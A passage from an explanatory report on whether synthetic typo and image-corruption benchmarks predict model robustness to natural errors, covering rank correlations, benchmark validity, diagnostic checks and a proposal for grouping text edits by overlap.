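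| Gemma-7B-IT | 16.7% | 22 | 4.9% | 3 |

Falcon-7B is an extreme case, but removing it raises rho for relative drops only to −0.02 and for drops in points to 0.13.

Every question in the smaller set has an answer in the passage, while 226 of the 442 in the larger set do not. On those 226, a model earns credit for saying that it cannot answer, so a drop in score means that the edit led it to answer questions it had previously declined. This is a different failure from no longer finding an answer that is in the passage. Part of the disagreement may arise because the larger set tests for both failures.

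Sampling error could account for much of the rest. On the smaller set, models lost between 8 and 32 correct answers, with an average of 20 and a variance across models of about 34. Even if no edit turned a wrong answer into a right one, which would minimize sampling error, the choice of questions would give each model's count a variance of about 18, more than half of the total. On the larger set, it would account for 21 of a total variance of 73. If the models' errors are independent, the reliabilities of the two sets are at most 0.46 and 0.71, which limits the correlation between them to about 0.57. This limit would be lower if some edits helped models, and higher if models shared errors, because shared errors move all the drops together.

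Having only 22 models also makes the correlation between drops in points very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.42. Measured against a ceiling of 0.57, the upper end would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.7. A few hundred questions are therefore too few to establish that robustness to natural edits is consistent, even with 22 models and edits that lower each model's score by several points, but the two sets do not prove that it is inconsistent.

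Both sets are also biased toward edits that make models like BERT fail. The full test sets would avoid this bias, but performance drops on them are small, so ranking models by those drops would be even harder.

A second check uses seven other reading-comprehension datasets, on which Wu and colleagues tested 13 of the models without selecting questions based on earlier failures. Average relative drops ranged from 3.9% on a yes-or-no dataset to 22.2% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. Three of the seven datasets come from one project, in which people wrote questions to defeat BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. These three are as similar as separate datasets are likely to be, but the rho values for relative drops between each pair are 0.22, −0.22 and −0.19. With only 13 models, none of these values differs significantly from zero.

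Pairs of natural tests built by one method have produced rho values near zero for score drops. A similarly low rho between natural and synthetic typos would therefore not be enough to show that synthetic typos are a poor substitute. Only a study with a second natural version of the same questions could tell whether the synthetic errors caused the low correlation.

Wu and colleagues also found that one likely reason individual edits do harm is that they change the sentence containing the answer. They compared questions on which at least one BERT-type model failed after the edit with questions that all such models still answered correctly. Among answerable questions, that sentence was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. The purpose of the edit made little difference, and even vandalism sometimes helped a model.

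## What disagreement says about a benchmark's validity

If a synthetic typo benchmark and a natural-error benchmark rank models differently, they may measure different abilities, or one of them may measure badly. Deciding between these explanations is a question of validity, a concept AI researchers borrowed from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance, which for a typo benchmark means performance on text from real users.

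A score can have one kind of validity without the other. Scores on clean text often predict which model will do best on natural typos, but they do not measure robustness to typos. A benchmark that imitates keyboard slips perfectly may be a good measure of how models cope with those slips. It may still predict little about how they handle text from phone users, whose software corrects most slips and sometimes inserts the wrong word.

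In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, and 308 did not. The reviewers classed another 119 benchmarks as already realistic.

Besides drops in accuracy, *Brittlebench* reports a brittleness score, which can reflect guessing as well as brittleness. The score is the share of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers that occurs between versions of the same question. The rest comes from some questions being harder than others. A model that knew nothing and guessed afresh on each of 15 versions would score about 93%, since nearly all its variation would be within questions. The score is high for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Brittlebench* suggests that this is because many models have reached similar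 levels of competence, but guessing could also produce a high score.

One way to test construct validity is to check that a score correlates with measures of similar abilities (convergent validity) and not with measures of different ones (discriminant validity). Score drops on synthetic typos should therefore correlate more strongly with drops on natural typos than with general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why general ability is hard to exclude. Social scientists use factor models to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores. When researchers applied factor models to language models, the main "ability" they found was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns proposes a model in which size affects abilities, abilities affect scores, and scores include measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard,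 it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than existing scaling-law methods did. A typo study can more simply check whether the two kinds of drop still correlate among models of similar size.

### What each use of a synthetic score requires

Someone choosing a model needs the synthetic test to rank the candidates correctly, at least near the top. The evidence should come from models whose clean scores and training are similar to the candidates', and the synthetic order should match the natural one better than the clean order does. It also helps to report how far the synthetic test's top model falls below the best candidate in natural noisy score. Among NoiseQA's seven versions of BERT, this gap was only 0.38 points for keyboard errors, although tau was 0.

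Rank agreement alone does not show how much accuracy a model will lose in service. If the synthetic test overstates every model's loss by the same factor, an analyst can correct for this by measuring the ratio of natural to synthetic loss on some models and applying it to others. In NoiseQA, the first three models together lost 8.51 F1 to natural keyboard errors and 36.78 to synthetic ones, a ratio of 0.23. RoBERTa lost 7.45 to synthetic errors, so the predicted natural loss is 1.72. The actual loss was 1.05, so the correction removes most of the error, but the estimate is still 64% too high. Before relying on such an estimate, a team should repeat this exercise leaving out each tested model in turn, using a natural sample with the same mix of errors as its users' text.

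A stress test is meant to find failures, so its errors can be more frequent or more severe than those of ordinary users. It doesn't have to rank models the way natural errors do or produce a realistic drop in performance. But people must still be able to answer the questions, the test must cover a wide range of errors, and the failures must recur when the model runs again. The tester should then look for the same failures in text that people typed, because a failure that never occurs there may not be worth fixing. A stress test alone can't show that one model is more robust than another, which requires the same evidence as choosing a model.

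### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Several problems can make a synthetic and a natural test disagree even if they measure the same ability. It makes sense to check for them in this order, because sampling error affects every later check and noise level is easier to adjust than the type of error:

1. **Sampling error.** Calculate the agreement between two natural versions of the same items, then subtract the agreement between a natural version and the synthetic one. Bootstrap this difference. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show that the synthetic errors caused the disagreement. Published benchmarks seldom provide what this check requires. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so the analyst will usually need each model's answer to each question.
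2. **Unequal noise levels.** Generate the synthetic version again at the natural noise level. If the disagreement disappears, the noise level caused it.
3. **Different placement or types of error.** Keep the noise level fixed and change one feature at a time, using the four versions in the table below.
4. **Altered answers.** Have people answer a sample of the items in each version without seeing the originals. If altered answers are common, check the remaining items too, remove the spoilt ones from every version and recalculate. Count unreadable responses separately. Bean and colleagues recommend letting a model retry after a formatting failure, so that the test does not confuse formatting with the ability it is supposed to measure.
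5. **Training on similar edits.** Add a second synthetic test with a different kind of edit that is equally hard for models with no special training. A model that does much worse on the second test probably benefited from training on edits like those in the first.

For the third check, the four versions combine two ways of choosing the words with two ways of misspelling them:

| | Misspelt as a person would | Misspelt by the program |
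|---|---|---|
| Words that the typist got wrong | natural version | program's edits in the typist's words |
| Words that the program chose | transplanted misspellings | synthetic version |

Versions in the same column differ only in which words are misspelled, and versions in the same row differ only in how the words are misspelled. Transplanted misspellings exist only for words in the source list, so the program should choose words from that list for both versions in the bottom row. Otherwise, those two versions could differ in which words are misspelled as well as how.

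Removing spoilt items makes the test smaller, so the analyst should then repeat the first check. If a disagreement survives all five, the remaining explanation is that the two tests measure different abilities. To estimate how different, the analyst can compare agreement within each kind of test with agreement between them. Suppose that two typists and two runs of the program each produce a version of the test, and the analyst calculates every set of drops on a different part of the items. The invented correlations are:

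- 0.6 between the two typists
- 0.8 between the two runs of the program
- 0.3 between a typist and the program

The observed correlation of 0.3 has a ceiling of √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.69, so the true correlation is about 0.3/0.69 = 0.43. The tests therefore measure related but different abilities. If the correlation between the two typists had been 0.1 instead of 0.6, the ceiling would have been 0.28, and 0.3 would have been consistent with complete agreement.

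A real difference in rankings would be worth investigating because the benchmarks may test different skills. Random edits mostly test whether a model can recognise a damaged word, while speech recognition errors often require it to notice that a correctly spelt word is wrong. A model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### When models have trained on similar edits

Research on images directly tests the fifth cause. ImageNet-C is a widely used benchmark that applies 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise and blur, to photographs. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a model with ordinary training. That model's error rate was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new benchmark.

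They then tested seven models trained on images altered to improve robustness. All seven had higher error rates on the new benchmark than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced errors by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new benchmark. It fell from fifth place among the seven to last. Tau between the two rankings, calculated from the published error rates, is 0.62.

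Five other models, which did not rely mainly on altered training images, showed no consistent decline. This suggests that the seven models had partly learned the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, and makes it unlikely that the new corruptions were simply harder.

Leaving the test's exact edits out of training does not prevent this. In another experiment, models trained on overlaid copies of shifted images became better at recognising images with motion blur, although none had trained on motion blur. Mintun and colleagues also found that a model could do well on a test even if only a small fraction of its training images resembled those in the test. If the same is true of text, a modest number of artificial typos in a language model's training data could raise its score on a synthetic typo test.

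A text version of this check needs only the models' answers, so it also works for commercial models with undisclosed training data. One synthetic test could use slips to neighbouring keys, and the other could use phonetic spellings and misplaced spaces. Making the two tests equally difficult is hard because most language models have already seen typos in web text, and few can serve as an untrained baseline.

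### Natural test sets are samples too

A natural test set reflects particular typists, devices and instructions, so it is not automatically the right standard for judging a synthetic one. NoiseQA and READIN, for example, show how well models handle uncorrected typing. If a service's users type on phones with autocorrect, a good simulation of autocorrect might predict a model's performance there better than either set.

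The choice of questions also affects validity. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, and another 27.0% took some of their items that way. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. A retyped benchmark has a similar limitation, because the typists add natural errors to questions that are usually tidier than real users' questions.

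Some natural test sets also depend on a particular model. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that one model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary images came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The way researchers selected the photographs determined much of this result, even though no one altered them.

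Natural sets can also disagree with each other, as Wu and colleagues' two did, so the best standard for predictive validity is a sample from the service itself. A team could draw users' messages at random, have people correct them, and score the models on both versions. The sample should include messages without mistakes, because a set of only mistyped messages would overstate the average loss.

### How image researchers chose predictive corruptions

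To build better synthetic tests, Laugros and colleagues looked for a way to choose synthetic corruptions that predict how models will perform on images with natural changes. They started with 40 candidates, including blurs, rotations and changes of colour, and grouped those that seemed to test the same weakness.

The grouping relies on a measure that Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, had introduced. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on one makes it more robust to the other. Robustness here is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images. For corruptions A and B, the score is the average of two ratios:

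- the gain on B from training on A, divided by the gain on B from training on B
- the gain on A from training on B, divided by the gain on A from training on A

Suppose an ordinary model keeps 60% of its accuracy on noisy images and 50% on blurred ones. Training on noise raises these figures to 90% and 60%, while training on blur raises them to 75% and 90%. On blurred images, training on noise therefore adds 10 points and training on blur adds 40, a ratio of 0.25. On noisy images, training on blur adds 15 points and training on noise adds 30, a ratio of 0.5. The overlap between noise and blur is the average of the two ratios, 0.375. A negative average counts as 0, and a corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself.

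The full procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the overlap between every pair of the 40 corruptions, using small models that differ only in their training images.
2. Group corruptions that have similar patterns of overlap with all the others. A clustering algorithm produced six groups. Five were easy to interpret, as spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortions, and the sixth was a mixture.
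3. Check the groups on 21 other models by correlating the models' drops on every pair of corruptions. The average correlation was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for two in different groups.
4. Build a benchmark by drawing the same number of corruptions at random from each group.

The check in step 3 is convincing because it uses models that were not used to form the groups. Errors in the shared clean score would raise correlations both within and between groups, so they cannot easily explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.10.

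Laugros and colleagues then measured how well different selections predicted drops on five natural test sets. With six corruptions in total, the average correlation was 0.668 when all six came from two groups and 0.716 when each came from a different group. Balance also helped. For benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the correlation was 0.740 when the groups had equal numbers and 0.680 in the most unequal selections. The best results came from three corruptions in each of the six groups. The table compares these selections with two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, which applies gradual changes to images:

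| Natural test set | Even selections of 18 corruptions | The two existing benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 0.729 | 0.642 and 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.707 | 0.565 and 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.725 | 0.641 and 0.511 |
| ObjectNet, unusual angles and backgrounds | 0.796 | 0.807 and 0.823 |
| ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original data collection | 0.785 | 0.857 and 0.920 |
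| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 and 0.650 |

The even selections predicted the first three sets better, but did slightly worse on ObjectNet and clearly worse on ImageNet-V2. The average gain over the better existing benchmark is only 0.046, while a single correlation of 0.70 across 21 models has a standard error of about 0.11. The differences between correlations may have smaller standard errors because every correlation uses the same models, but Laugros and colleagues do not test these differences.

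They also leave the ImageNet-V2 result unexplained, but clean accuracy may be the reason. Taori and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicted ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, so a benchmark whose results closely follow clean accuracy would predict ImageNet-V2 well even if it didn't measure robustness. They also compared effective robustness, the part of a score that clean accuracy doesn't predict. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The two studies used different models and corruptions, but the contrast suggests that some of the high correlations in the table come from clean accuracy.

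Researchers can also use the overlapping score to find what a benchmark leaves out. Laugros and colleagues found two corruptions, a coloured border and a coloured square covering part of the image, that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. Three of four models known to do well on ImageNet-C did worse than an ordinary model on both corruptions.

Picking corruptions by name is less reliable. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models' average score over 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with their score on photographs taken in bad weather or at night. For single conditions, the correlations varied widely:

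| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Likewise, a program called "keyboard errors" may not be the best predictor of how models handle real keyboard errors. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for collecting real images. They correlated scores rather than drops in score, so differences in general ability may account for much of the 0.759 correlation.

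### A proposal for text

The same approach could work for typos. The following is a proposal, not an established method:

1. List about 30 kinds of edit, including missing, extra, swapped and neighbouring letters, misplaced spaces, lost apostrophes, phonetic spellings, and wrong words of the sort that automatic correction inserts.
2. Take a small open language model and train one copy on clean text and one on each kind of edit, altering half of the training examples. Score every copy on clean items and on every kind of edit, at one noise level.
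3. Calculate the overlaps and group the edits.
4. Check the groups on at least 20 other models. Drops should correlate more strongly within groups than between them.
5. Draw equal numbers of edits from the groups and set the overall noise level to match natural text.
6. Compare the result with a natural test set that played no part in the design. The new suite should predict natural drops better than an existing typo program does, and natural noisy scores better than the clean scores do.

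The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. Testing 30 kinds of edit requires 31 trained copies of the model and 961 evaluations. Laugros and colleagues needed two weeks on one graphics processor to train 30 small image models. Groups found with a small language model may also not apply to a large one. Two image models with different designs gave very similar overlaps, but both were far smaller than current language models.

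A more technical problem is that the overlapping score divides by the gain from training. Image models start with little robustness, so they can gain a lot, but a language model may already cope well with many typos. If training on missing letters raises the share of accuracy a model keeps from 96% to 97%, the divisor is one point, and a sampling error of half a point in the numerator changes the score by 0.5. A higher noise level would make the gains larger, but the groups might then differ from those at ordinary levels.

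Setting negative overlaps to 0 also discards useful information. In Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, training a French translation system on human misspellings made it worse at handling keyboard errors. A text version should keep the negative values so developers can see which edits they should not treat as interchangeable.

Researchers could skip the training and group edits by how strongly existing models' drops on them correlate. This would cost less and could include commercial models. It would require a separate set of models to check the result, and large test sets, because small ones measure drops too unreliably to form stable groups.

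Taking equal numbers from each group is a reasonable default when no one knows what errors users will make. It is wrong for estimating the loss in a particular service, because common errors should count for more there. A team with logs of its users' text can weight the groups by how often each kind of error occurs. The team would also need to check the groups for each language and input method.

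The last obstacle is the shortage of natural data. Laugros and colleagues could compare their selections with five natural sets for the same image-recognition task, but the natural typo sets cover different tasks and languages. A researcher who tuned a typo suite to agree with one of them would need a second set for the same task to test whether the agreement holds for new data.
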